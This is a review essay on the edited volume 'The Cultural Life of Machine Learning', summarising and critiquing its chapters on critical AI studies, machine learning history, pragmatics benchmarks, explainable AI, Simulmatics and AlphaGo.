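# The Cultural Life of Machine Learning (2021), edited by Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle

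## What the book is and what its editors propose

*The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* is a collection of nine essays on how machine learning came about, how its practitioners work and what their systems do in society. The essays draw on history, sociology, and media, communication, cultural and information studies. Palgrave Macmillan published the book online on 30 November 2020 and dated it 2021. One editor, Jonathan Roberge, held a Canada Research Chair in digital culture at INRS, a research institute in Quebec. The other, Michael Castelle, taught at the University of Warwick and has degrees in computer science and sociology. Their subtitle, *An Incursion into Critical AI Studies*, names the field they hoped to build, in which researchers in the humanities and social sciences would examine AI's assumptions, history and power as well as its effects.

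The book began as a workshop of the same name, held in Montreal on 10 October 2018 as a side event to the annual conference of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). In the call for papers, AoIR's *CfP* (2018), Roberge, Castelle and a third organiser, Thomas Crosbie of the Royal Danish Defence College, asked how best to build a field called "Critical AI Studies" that would be broad in scope but still attentive to detail. They suggested approaching it through epistemology, agency and governmentality.

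Epistemology meant treating machine learning as knowledge that particular people make in particular laboratories. The organisers complained that only insiders had written histories of the field, and that they told a story of rise, fall and second rise culminating in deep learning. Under agency, the organisers asked what it means for a machine learning system to act, citing examples such as Amazon's Echo, which turns speech into purchases. Governmentality is Michel Foucault's word for how a field gets organised, by whom and to what ends. The organisers worried that anyone could have the algorithms while Google and Facebook kept the data. The book's introduction keeps the first two themes but replaces the third with interpretation, and questions of government come up in the later chapters instead.

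### Machine learning, deep learning and "end-to-end"

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. *Data science and automation in the process of theorizing* borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Ethem Alpaydin. People can turn speech into written words but cannot explain how they do it, so nobody can write down the rules. Engineers instead collect many recordings with their transcripts and use an algorithm to fit a function that converts speech to text. The function need not work the way people do, as long as its output makes sense to them.

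Deep learning does this with a neural network of many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. During training, the network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss function measures how wrong it is. The training algorithm then uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss *L* changes with each weight *w*. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, *w* ← *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process over many examples.

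Older speech recognisers used one component to turn sound into acoustic features, another to predict phonemes and another to assemble words, and engineers tuned each more or less separately. In an end-to-end system, a single network converts sound to text, and engineers no longer decide what the stages in between should be. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust every layer.

### The case for an end-to-end sociology

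In the book's introduction, *Toward an End-to-End Sociology of 21st-Century Machine Learning*, Roberge and Castelle (2021) observe that the technology changes so quickly that a close study of one technique may be out of date by the time it is published, while commentary that avoids technical detail explains little about it. They want analyses that "generalize", the term engineers use when a model works on new examples. They propose a sociology that follows machine learning "from historical genesis to sociotechnical innovation to political impact and back again". The words "back again" draw on an analogy with neural networks, in which what a system does in the world affects what researchers build next, much as error is passed back through a network.

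In their introduction, Roberge and Castelle acknowledge earlier social research on rule-based AI and take up its questions for systems that learn from data. Steve Woolgar asked in 1985 why there was no sociology of machines, and suggested that AI gave sociologists a reason to reconsider whether only humans behave socially. Brian Bloomfield's collection on the question of AI followed in 1987, and Ronald Schwartz's article on AI as a sociological phenomenon in 1989. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years among the builders of expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules. In 1993 she described how these engineers treated knowledge as a substance to extract from an expert's head, and overlooked what the expert did but could not put into words.

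The editors reject two habits in more recent work. Some researchers go upstream and try to repair bias in the making of a system. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown in 2018 that commercial gender classifiers failed most often on darker-skinned women, and the upstream response is to rebalance the photographs and retrain. That may well fix the error rate, but it doesn't address why companies wanted to sort faces by gender. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, whom the editors cite, had already called "solving" bias a seductive diversion. Other researchers stay downstream, taking the finished system as given and counting its impacts on society. The editors give an example from Montreal, the city of their workshop. Neither group is wrong about the part it studies, and the measured disparities are real findings. Roberge and Castelle object that both neglect the stage in between, where people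 choose the data, the architecture and the measure of success.

The editors also refuse to treat models as black boxes that sociologists cannot study. A sociologist can read the research papers and the code, examine the training data where a company releases it, and watch engineers at work, even though nobody can tell what a network does by looking at its millions of weights.

The editors find three traits in the culture of machine learning. The first is a pragmatic focus on models, in which a model that predicts well counts as a success even if no one can explain why it does. The second is flexibility. The organisers had noted in AoIR's call that researchers took models that companies had trained on huge private datasets and put them to new uses with images, speech and text. This trait has since become more pronounced. *Is Language Social Action?* (Castelle, 2026) describes language models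 trained on dozens of languages and millions of lines of code, then tuned on sample dialogues, which people now use both to write software and to populate simulated towns.

The third is self-reference, and here the editors remark on how readily people take game-playing agents for signs of superintelligence. Games suit learning programs unusually well because they have fixed rules and a score, and the people who pick the game are often the people who build the player. A win then meets a standard that the field set for itself. The remark is a fair warning about drawing conclusions from games, but it does not settle how capable the systems are, because a field can choose flattering tests and still make rapid progress.

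### Meaning and context

Roberge and Castelle's most testable claim in the introduction is that machine learning handles meaning well when it stays the same wherever a word or image appears, but poorly when it depends on the situation. They attribute this weakness to machine learning's use of surrounding text in place of context.

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, imagine a timid house guest who asks a host seated by an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The question is literally about the host's comfort, but the guest wants the window shut. Linguists call this kind of suggested meaning an implicature, and the same question from someone else in another room would imply something different. In a textbook that the editors cite, John Lyons defined the context of an utterance as the relevant surrounding text, or co-text, together with the relevant features of the situation. Durt, in *The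 Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, starts from the same definition and argues that a language model only ever has co-text.

The way language models process text makes this point plausible. A model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. In the word embeddings of the early 2010s, each word had one fixed list of numbers, which had meaning only relative to the numbers of other words. Castelle compares this to a rigid version of Saussure's structural linguistics. Later models recompute each word's numbers from the words around it, so "bat" gets different numbers near "cave" than near "pitcher". This greatly improved how models handle co-text, but they still receive information about the physical setting, such as the draught from the window, only if somebody types it in.

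Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, provide more recent evidence on the claim. They tested eight models on scenes from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The models had to pick the line that completes a joke, recognise irony, or work out what a character implied by breaking a conversational rule, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

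| Percentage correct | Native speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, humour | 66.0 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 41.7 |
| English, irony | 85.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 54.4 |
| English, broken rules | 79.0 | 86.7 | 65.0 | 52.7 |
| Chinese, humour | 66.5 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 42.3 |
| Chinese, irony | 90.0 | 95.0 | 78.3 | 52.3 |
| Chinese, broken rules | 91.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 49.0 |

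Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the native speakers on five of six tasks and fell one point short on the sixth, with its built-in reasoning off or nearly off. Memory may explain some of this, because the correct punchline was always the one from the script, and Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the dialogue. The human baseline is also small. Even so, a model that could not handle irony or hints would not score this well in two languages.

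The weaker models look much more like the ones the editors had in mind. All eight did worse on the television scenes than on short items that researchers had written for the purpose. Their errors tended to be literal readings. On Chinese irony, literal answers made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the humans', though the second figure is uncertain because people made few errors.

Arai and Ren got a less favorable result in May 2026, with models from 2024 and 2025. They held a question fixed, changed the situation around it, and asked which of five comments the speaker was implying. On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the human consensus 67% of the time, against 88% for people. (These figures come from the results table; the introduction gives 76% and 89%, with GPT-4o as the best model.) The gap is probably smaller than it looks. They had kept only items on which at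 least four in five annotators agreed, which almost automatically raises the human score, and they picked the hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed on them. In one error, an older sibling offered to carry a younger one's shopping, and a model interpreted this as an insult implying that the younger one clearly couldn't handle it alone.

The original claim, that machine learning struggles with situated meaning, no longer holds for the best models on written material. A defender of the editors could fairly reply that in both tests somebody had already written the situation down. The sentence about the guest and the window had picked out the two facts that mattered, timidity and a draught, from everything else in the room, and picking out such facts is a large part of how people understand each other. *Co-textual dopes* (Pütz, 2025) makes a related point about ordinary chats.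 In its account, the person and the machine produce the co-text together, but the machine plays a passive part in establishing the context because the user keeps steering it towards what matters.

The reply gets harder to sustain as systems gain other sources of input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, expects the picture to change now that memories, cameras and tools give models context nobody typed. Durt disagrees, because connecting a sensor to a language model only gives it more data that relate to other data, which is more co-text. But if everything that enters the machine counts as co-text by definition, no performance could count against the claim, and it is no longer about what machine learning struggles with. A sceptic may add that eyes, too, deliver only signals. Durt would answer that a child already lives among things that matter to it before it learns the word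 "cat", and that no stream of data supplies this. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that difference shows up in behaviour. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that models do abstract meaning, but it traces some failures of AI agents to this difference, since people learn about actions and consequences largely through non-linguistic experience.

Castelle's own view has changed somewhat. In his 2026 commentary, he notes that language models, unlike people, have no bodies and cannot update their weights with each interaction. He recommends the word "co-text" in a footnote. But he mainly argues that simulations with language models support an old anthropological thesis that language is social action, against sociologists who had treated it as mere data. *Language machines* (Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun, 2026) also stresses how far these models upset older linguistics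 by producing human-like language without rule-based structures.

### Explainable AI and hermeneutics

Engineers use the term "explainable AI" for techniques that show people why a model produced a given output. If a bank's model turns down a loan, for example, the technique might show how heavily the applicant's income and length of employment each weighed in the decision. Roberge and Castelle call this work "largely (if unconsciously) a positivist project", one that treats an explanation as a fact inside the model that can be found with the right instrument. They argue that it leaves out hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation.

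Hans-Georg Gadamer, the best-known modern figure in that tradition, argued that readers always bring expectations from their own situation to a text. Some of these expectations don't fit the text, and understanding develops through the interaction between reader and text. Jürgen Habermas objected that a tradition can also perpetuate domination, so interpreters have to criticise what they inherit. The editors cite both, and Roberge had written about "critical hermeneutics" a decade earlier.

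This matters at the bank, where the applicant wants to know what to change, a regulator wants to know whether the rule is lawful, and the engineer wants to know whether the model relies on a mistake in the data. One list of weightings will not serve all of them. The editors are right about this, but some computer scientists shared their view. Tim Miller, whom they cite, had drawn on psychology and philosophy to argue that people explain by contrast (why this and not that?), select a few causes from many, and fit the explanation to the listener. His account is not hermeneutics by name, but it is hard to call it positivism.

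Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026 complicates the charge further, because much of it works inside the network. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that appears with a certain kind of text, label it, and then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the output changes. If suppressing the pattern stops the model from refusing requests, that result does not depend on the observer's horizon, in Gadamer's sense. To choose the label, someone reads the passages that activate the pattern most strongly and decides that they have "politeness" in common, when "refusal" or "customer service" might fit as well. Further experiments can rule out some labels, but a person still has to think of the candidates. A defender of the editors can fairly say that this step involves interpretation and that engineers seldom discuss it as such, but that does not undermine the causal result.

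The editors' claim about context would benefit from causal evidence. Cao and colleagues suspect that models choose literal answers because those answers share so much vocabulary with the utterance, but they acknowledge that counting wrong answers cannot reveal the mechanism, though an experiment on a model's internal activity might. Asking the model for its reasons is no substitute for such an experiment. When Arai and Ren made models write a justification before answering, o3 stayed at 67%, GPT-5 Mini rose from 56% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65% to 62%.

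The neglect of interpretive disciplines has eased a little since 2021, though perhaps not in the way the editors would have chosen. According to Castelle, papers at the leading language-technology conferences increasingly cite linguistic anthropology and the sociologists of conversation Erving Goffman and Harvey Sacks, but almost no contemporary sociological theory. The "positivist" label has meanwhile spread. *Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data* applies it to any account that traces downstream harm to an upstream cause. That seems too broad, since an end-to-end sociology also has to trace harms to causes.

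### A method or an attitude?

As a method, the engineering analogy has two weaknesses. First, end-to-end training works because a loss function measures the error, which is then used to adjust every weight. A sociologist who follows a system from laboratory to courtroom has no such measure, and the analogy offers no way to work out what to correct when the account goes wrong. Second, engineers train end-to-end so that they can stop specifying the intermediate stages, whereas the editors want scholars to examine those stages closely, which makes their proposal more like the old assembly line with an observer at each station.

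Other researchers offer more definite instructions. In *Theory In, Theory Out*, which the editors mention as a comparable framework, Radford and Joseph (2020) go through the building and assessment of models step by step and ask where social theory can answer a question that technique cannot. *The practices and politics of machine learning* (2025), a field guide for ethnographers, identifies four moments to observe: when engineers choose which features of the raw data to extract, when they turn these into lists of numbers, when they group the results, and when the world changes so that the data no longer match it. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights*, a sociology dissertation from Lund, covers much of the editors' route for a single technology, computer vision, from the development of models to their use in new settings. In the editors' own volume, the contributors each cover part of that route.

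"End-to-end" is therefore mostly an attitude, but a useful one, because it prompts a reader to ask which part of the process a study has skipped. The DRInQ test, for example, compares machines with people, but it also partly measures how far people disagree with GPT-4o about stories GPT-4o made up, which a reader could not tell from the accuracy scores alone. Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions by hand, then had GPT-4o expand them to 300 and invent the situations and implied comments. They recruited 62 annotators online, who chose the readings that became the standard. On the hardest items, the annotators' consensus matched GPT-4o's intended meaning only 27% of the time.

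## How machines came to be taught to classify, learn and predict

Engineers were already arguing in the 1960s about what an accuracy score means. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, the book's second chapter, the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2020) uses that dispute to tell a different history of the field from the usual one.

In the usual history, the insiders' story that the workshop's organisers complained about, neural networks rise, fall and rise again. The fall is an "AI winter", in which researchers who promised too much lose their funding. Mendon-Plasek objects that this makes the years up to the late 1970s look almost empty, when researchers in pattern recognition were busy teaching machines to classify letters, images and signals from examples. They did much of this work in corporate laboratories such as Bell and IBM, on particular military problems, while university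 AI groups had freer grants from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The rise and fall of AI funding is therefore a poor guide to what pattern recognition researchers did. Mendon-Plasek also suggests, though only in passing, that a shake-up at the Department of Defense explains the winters better than overpromising does.

### The letters A and O

In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, published papers on a machine that would learn to recognise patterns. They worked on it over lunch and after hours, using a computer that the laboratory's air-defence project no longer needed full time. They chose printed A's and O's as the test because straight lines seemed too simple and faces too complicated.

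Each letter became a grid of 90 by 90 cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white. An operation called averaging removed isolated specks. Another, called edging, kept only the black cells whose surroundings were lopsided, which brought out edges and corners. Running these operations in a suitable order left a few blobs, and the machine counted them to tell an A from an O. Finding that order took trial and error on labelled examples, and Selfridge did not mind whether a person or a computer did this. Counting blobs could not, however, separate a C from a U.

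Dinneen called any image, however cluttered, a configuration. He defined a pattern as "an equivalence class consisting of all those configurations which cause the same output". If *f*(*x*) is the machine's output for image *x*, then two images are equivalent when *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), and the letter A is the set of images for which *f*(*x*) = "A". The definition assumes no ideal A that the printed ones copy, and the members of the set need not share any single feature. If the machine mistakes a smudge for an A, the smudge still belongs to the class, and only a human reader's label shows the mistake.

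Selfridge wanted to mechanise what Mendon-Plasek calls contextual significance, the judgement of what matters in a given setting. Selfridge held that "experience alone affects the kind of thing we regard as significant", and saw no reason why a machine could not get its experience from labelled images. Context here means something narrower than the social situations that concern Roberge and Castelle. The British physicist Donald MacKay added that a pattern is always a pattern for some agent with something to do, so nobody can define the problem properly before saying who will use the answer. Researchers of the time considered it a virtue that a machine worked for one narrow purpose. Companies that now reuse a classifier far from its original setting have dropped that restriction.

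For years, reading machines that could learn remained mostly an ambition. As late as 1968, commercial machines compared each typed character with a stored template. J. Rabinow, who reviewed the state of the art that year, wrote that no customer had ever asked for a machine that programmed itself, but "we all think it would be fun to make one".

### Why laboratories could not compare their scores

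John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute wanted a computer to read handwritten Fortran programs on paper coding sheets. A television camera turned each character into a grid of 24 by 24 cells. The group trained the system on three alphabets from each of 12 writers and tested it on alphabets from four others. It got 80% of the characters right. Munson thought it could reach 85%, and perhaps 90%. Fortran's grammar restricts which characters can follow which, and the group hoped to use that to raise the accuracy of the finished text to 99%.

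At about the same time, a project at the RAND Corporation reported a much higher figure, 90 to 95%, but its users wrote with a light pen and the computer followed each stroke as they made it, whereas Munson's system had only the finished mark. Even among systems that read from paper, the figures depended on who had written the samples and how the laboratory had digitised and cleaned them. Cleaning was risky, because a program that removes specks before identifying the character may remove part of it. Munson divided the work into five stages, from preparing the data to using the context, and warned that changing one stage alters the demands on the others.

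A worse problem, according to Mendon-Plasek, was that the same letter could have opposite feature values in two laboratories' data. A program that did well on one set might then fail on the other for reasons unrelated to its quality. Shared test data would have helped, but they cost money, and few laboratories built them unless a funder insisted.

### What an error costs

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, had proposed a different measure in 1957. He pointed out that errors differ in their consequences, which a count of errors doesn't reflect. Reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9, presumably because a clerk would notice an asterisk in a column of figures.

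Chow borrowed the remedy from the statistician Abraham Wald, who had described statistics as a game against Nature. Nature chooses the true state of affairs, and the experimenter chooses a rule for deciding what it is, or for gathering more evidence first. A loss function, *L*(*d*, *k*), gives the cost of making decision *d* when the truth is *k*. For an image *x*, the expected loss of a decision is the sum of its possible costs, each weighted by its probability:

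*R*(*d* | *x*) = Σₖ *L*(*d*, *k*) · *P*(*k* | *x*)

The machine should make the decision for which this sum is smallest. For example (the numbers are not Chow's), suppose a character is a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 9 with probability 0.45. The penalty is 10 for misreading the character and 1 for rejecting it so that a person has to look at it.

| Decision | Cost if it is a 4 | Cost if it is a 9 | Expected loss |
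|---|---|---|---|
| Read "4" | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Read "9" | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A machine built to make the fewest errors classifies the character as "4", because 4 is the likelier answer. A machine built to minimise risk rejects the character, because with these costs it should name one only when its probability is above 90%. If a misreading cost 2 instead of 10, the expected loss of answering "4" would fall to 0.9, and the machine should read the same image without help. The cost of a mistake depends on the bank or post office that uses the machine, not on the image.

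Chow left open which features to measure and how a machine might learn them. In 1962 N. Abramson and D. Braverman used the same framework to show how a machine could learn the statistics of each category from earlier examples. They had the method and notation of what was later called supervised learning, which works from labelled examples. By 1964 researchers were contrasting it with the "nonsupervised" case, in which nobody knows the categories beforehand. Mendon-Plasek thinks these terms lasted because laboratories could use them to judge one another's machines, and because researchers with assorted clever prototypes could use them to claim to be a discipline, with its own conferences and jobs.

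Many of the engineers who built the machines ignored the theory until the early 1970s. It needed probabilities that were hard to measure on real equipment, and it was written in a forbidding style of theorem and proof. It also didn't explain how to turn things in the world into lists of numbers. Richard Duda and Peter Hart admitted in a 1973 textbook that nobody had a generally useful way to do this, so each problem area had its own tricks.

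Deep learning later filled much of that gap, because a network trained end to end learns its own features. Mendon-Plasek shows convincingly that researchers had settled by the early 1960s what a machine learning problem looks like. But a reader still needs the history of neural networks, data and computing power to understand why the approach began to work so well half a century later.

### Perspective and its repair

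Mendon-Plasek's modern case is Perspective, a tool that Google and its offshoot Jigsaw released in 2017 to help moderators find abusive comments. At least ten crowd workers rated each of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They counted a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The developers fitted a neural network to the ratings, then used it in place of the workers to label 63 million comments.

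Perspective soon gave "I am a gay black woman" an 87% chance of seeming toxic, compared with 20% for "I am a man". The developers explained that words such as "gay" and "black" appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments, so the network had come to treat them as signs of abuse. They added harmless comments containing the same words and retrained the network, which reduced the problem.

The repair follows Selfridge's logic closely. The developers supplied more examples instead of writing a better definition of toxicity, and the network adjusted the class to fit them. The project's manager had said that the team did not want "some central definition" of good and bad. But someone still had to decide that this error mattered more than the others the network was making. In Chow's scheme, that decision would appear in a table showing how much each kind of error counted, where people could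 dispute it, but in Perspective it went into the choice of extra comments, where few outsiders would think to look. In 2017 Google did advise moderators not to let the tool act on its own, which reduced the effect any single error could have.

### Labels and teachers

*Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) describes the years 1950 to 1953, when a few researchers in Britain wanted machines to be original more than accurate. MacKay imagined an artefact that would recognise a triangle by the movements needed to trace its outline, as a blindfolded person might. Anthony Oettinger, a visiting student at Cambridge, wrote a program that answered one number with another, and a person then sent it a third number to signal approval or disapproval. Random fluctuations made the program try new answers, and its learned responses faded if nobody renewed them. Andrew and Kathleen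 Booth described similar programs under the heading "machine learning" in a 1953 textbook, two years before anyone proposed a workshop on "artificial intelligence".

According to Mendon-Plasek, pattern recognition researchers before the 1980s rarely justified their programs by the percentage of correct answers. If so, the pragmatism that Roberge and Castelle find in machine learning, the view that predicting well is enough, is newer than the field. But three cases from the early 1950s are weak evidence for a claim about three decades, and Munson did report percentages, although he distrusted comparisons between them.

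The Booths distinguished two kinds of learning. A dog learns by reward and punishment without knowing what its trainer wants, while a child learning the piano knows the goal. Engineers later called supervised learning "learning with a teacher", where the teacher was a set of labels. In the book's third chapter, *What Kind of Learning Is Machine Learning?*, Reigeluth and Castelle (2020) compare this with the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and argue that the labels in machine learning hardly amount to a teacher.

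Vygotsky thought that children learn through other people, and through signs and tools made by others. *From structure to substance*, a study of citizen assemblies, quotes him calling this mediation "the central fact about our psychology". Someone who ties a knot in a handkerchief to remember an errand is using a sign to control their own memory. Children learn words in much the same way, first using them with adults and later to direct themselves. *There and Back Again* describes the zone of proximal development as the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with an experienced adult's support. In Vygotsky's example, two children both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old, but with some help one reaches the level of a nine-year-old and the other that of a twelve-year-old. Teachers work with this difference, which doesn't show up when the children take a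 test alone.

A labelled picture of an A supplies the right answer, but no hint or easier example. Guile (2023) concludes that machine learning is a cultural tool that can learn, though in a narrower sense of the word than Vygotsky's followers use. *Why machine learning is a misnomer* denies that the machines learn at all.

Developers of language models now use richer methods, such as training on human feedback, in which people compare two of the model's answers and say which is better. A second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If A scores one point higher, that chance is 73%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. As with Oettinger's program, people respond to the learner's own attempts, which isn't possible with a fixed set of labels.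 But a rater seldom knows what the model did badly on earlier, and the model receives a number without the rater's reasons, which puts it in roughly the position of the Booths' dog.

Training on written principles comes closer to the piano lesson. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using such principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits them better. On 22 January 2026 the company published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model trained this way uses other people's words to check its own conduct, which Vygotsky would at least have recognised as mediation. This is the best evidence against Reigeluth and Castelle's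 claim. But the constitution by itself is closer to a textbook than to a teacher, because it cannot notice that a reader has misunderstood it.

A teacher in Vygotsky's sense must find out what the learner can do only with help, give that help in words or other signs, and withdraw it as the learner takes over. Labels, scores and documents do not do this by themselves. An engineer who studies a model's mistakes and writes exercises for the next round of training does much of it. Perhaps another model could too. *Nursing students’ use of social media in their learning* quotes a definition from Vygotsky that allows for "capable peers" as well as adults, though he had human peers in mind. A user who coaches a chatbot through a problem also gives real help, but the model's weights do not change, so the help does not carry over to later conversations unless the system stores notes.

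Reigeluth and Castelle are right, then, about a classifier like Perspective. But their claim is too strong for current language models, which receive a good deal of teaching. Raters, authors and engineers each do part of it, and usually none of them follows a single learner from start to finish.

### Modelling the voter

Pattern recognition researchers hoped machines could classify societies as well as letters, and identify unstable governments. In the book's fourth chapter, *The Other Cambridge Analytics*, the communication scholar Fenwick McKelvey discusses the Simulmatics Corporation, which tried to do something similar with American voters. The company was in business by early 1959 and bankrupt by August 1970, as Digital Trends recounts, and it supplied reports to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. Its founders hoped to predict everything from purchases of Corn Flakes to urban unrest,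 according to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*.

The company's researchers, including the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, gathered opinion polls going back to 1952. They sorted the respondents into 480 types and the questions into 52 issue clusters, according to the historian Jill Lepore's account on the History News Network. One type consisted of white, Catholic, lower-income women in eastern cities who voted Democratic. For each type and issue, the computer stored how many people had been for, against or undecided. To forecast a state's vote, the researchers multiplied each type's expected support for a candidate by that type's share of the state's voters, then added up the results.

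They could then change an assumption and run the calculation again. To estimate how Kennedy's Catholicism might affect the vote, they assumed that Protestant Democrats with anti-Catholic views would desert him and that some Catholic Republicans would switch to him. The researchers wrote these rules themselves, so Simulmatics was not doing machine learning in the modern sense. Like pattern recognition, though, it treated very different individuals as equivalent because they shared a few features that somebody had chosen to record.

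McKelvey connects this with "thin citizenship", in which data about citizens substitute for their participation in politics. A campaign can consult the 480 types whenever it likes without telling the people they represent. This criticism is serious, but counting people by type can also bring their interests to a party's attention. The company's first report to the Democrats, in 1960, was about Black voters in northern cities and advised the party that a stronger stand on civil rights would win their votes.

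McKelvey's *SimPolitics* (2026) extends the chapter to book length. It covers the 1960s to the late 1980s, according to the publisher's distributor, Penguin Random House. Alongside the attempts to model voters, McKelvey follows a parallel effort to model the whole world, including the simulations that the Club of Rome used to warn of overpopulation. The book also changes the chapter's emphasis somewhat. McKelvey got the idea from a 1972 volume on computers in campaigning that gave Simulmatics one footnote and concentrated on databases and direct mail, which people at the time found more exciting. If mailing lists mattered more than simulation, thin citizenship owes more to routine record-keeping, and less to one firm's grand predictions, than the chapter might suggest. Mailing lists also reached individuals, while the simulation's 480 types did not.

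Simulated voters have come back. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes "silicon sampling", in which researchers give a language model a demographic profile and have it answer a survey as a person with that profile might. They do this because real surveys are expensive and fewer people respond to them. Artificial Societies, a start-up, sells such personas to businesses, but its co-founder James He told the New Statesman (2026) that he had reservations about using them in political campaigns, and said that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy "should speak to real people". Better accuracy would not remove that objection, because even a perfect forecast of a voter's answer does not involve talking to the voter. The Simulmatics types at least summarised answers that people had given to a pollster, whereas a persona can generate answers to questions that no voter has ever been asked.

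## Machines as actors, and who governs them

In the fifth chapter, "Machinic Encounters," the sociologist Ceyda Yolgörmez takes a relational approach to AI. Relational sociologists start from interactions among people and things, and treat qualities such as authority as products of those interactions. A teacher, for example, has authority only while the pupils go along with it. By the same reasoning, a machine's agency depends on how people and the machine respond to each other, so nobody can find it by inspecting the machine alone.

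In *Machines That Collaborate, Disrupt and Make Change Challenge Our Notion of Human-Centered*, Yolgörmez (2019) objected that AI scientists picture thinking machines as "self-contained", apart from the settings in which people make and use them. The omission is old. At their first meeting in 1949, members of the Ratio Club, a British dining society for cybernetics to which Alan Turing belonged, noted that none of them was a sociologist. Yolgörmez has since studied human-machine relations partly through artworks, as the Initiative for Indigenous Futures' *Ceyda Yolgörmez* describes. An artist may keep and respond to a strange answer from a machine that a clerk would usually report as a fault.

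This suggests how a relational sociologist would explain novelty in a machine's behaviour. An output is surprising relative to what somebody expected, and it becomes an innovation when people adopt it and change what they do. *Agentic Presence in Generative AI* (Berg, 2025) takes a similar approach to systems like ChatGPT, drawing on George Herbert Mead's view that a gesture gets its meaning from the response it prompts. *The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020) is less hopeful, and counts "the undetection of the new" among the faults of machine learning as a statistical instrument. Both positions could be right, since a model fitted to old data may miss a new kind of fraud and still write a sentence that surprises its reader.

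The relational account explains how people recognise something new better than it explains how the new thing arose. If the same audience watches two programs and only one surprises it, the difference must lie in the programs. Roumbanis (2025) takes a "substantialist" position on such questions. Substantialism generally holds that things have some character of their own before they enter into relations.

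### The match in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go is hard to search because a player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game may last 150 turns. KubeDojo's *AlphaGo* describes the two kinds of neural network the program used. A policy network narrowed the search to promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning so that the program did not have to play every line to the end.

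In DeepMind's 2016 paper, the search repeatedly follows the move with the largest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result found so far, and *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move and *N* is how often the search has tried it. A move that people rarely play has a small *P*. If the search tries it anyway and the results are good, *Q* rises and the search returns to it. This explains, without reference to an audience, how AlphaGo could depart from the human games it had learned from.

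The formula does not explain why people who had never played Go cared about the result. In the sixth chapter, *AlphaGo's Deep Play*, Werner Binder treats the match as a social drama. The anthropologist Victor Turner used that term for conflicts in which someone breaks a norm, a crisis grows, people try to repair the damage, and the sides either reconcile or split openly. "Deep play" comes from Jeremy Bentham, who meant gambling for stakes so high that no sensible person would take part. Clifford Geertz applied it to cockfights in Bali, where men bet heavily because their standing was at risk as well as their money. In Seoul the prize money meant little to Google, but many people thought Go required a kind of intuition that only humans had.

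Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, reports that Binder uses the drama to ask how the boundaries of intelligence, creativity and humanity might shift. After the match, the Korean Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan, the highest rank in the game. This fits Turner's scheme particularly well because it turned an intruder into a sort of member. But the scheme is flexible enough to fit most public contests, and would have fit a win for Lee just as easily.

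Binder (2024), in *Technology as (Dis-)Enchantment*, draws finer distinctions among stories about AlphaGo. They differ in how much wonder they attach to the program, and also in whether they are utopian or dystopian, a dimension Binder bases on Émile Durkheim's distinction between the pure and the impure sacred. The main storyline depended partly on what happened in the games, so publicists could not simply write it in advance.

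Sormani (2023), in *Interfacing AlphaGo*, looks much more closely at move 37 of the second game, which the press later took as a sign of superhuman intelligence. Using video of the broadcast, Sormani shows how much human work made the move intelligible, from its delivery at the board to the experts' first "ooh". Minocher points out that the study also corrects other scholars' claim that Lee left for a cigarette after move 37, which would suggest shock. Lee had gone out before the move.

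Minocher studies how Go players who were not at the matches responded to AlphaGo, reading 837 posts about it on the forum r/baduk and the newsletters of the American Go Association from 2016 to 2020. A *Nature* editorial had compared such machines to oracles and said that "they will demand faith". The players were calmer and doubted that beating one European champion amounted to mastery. One asked what AlphaGo could do for the game. They wanted help with endgames, practice problems and reviews of their own play.

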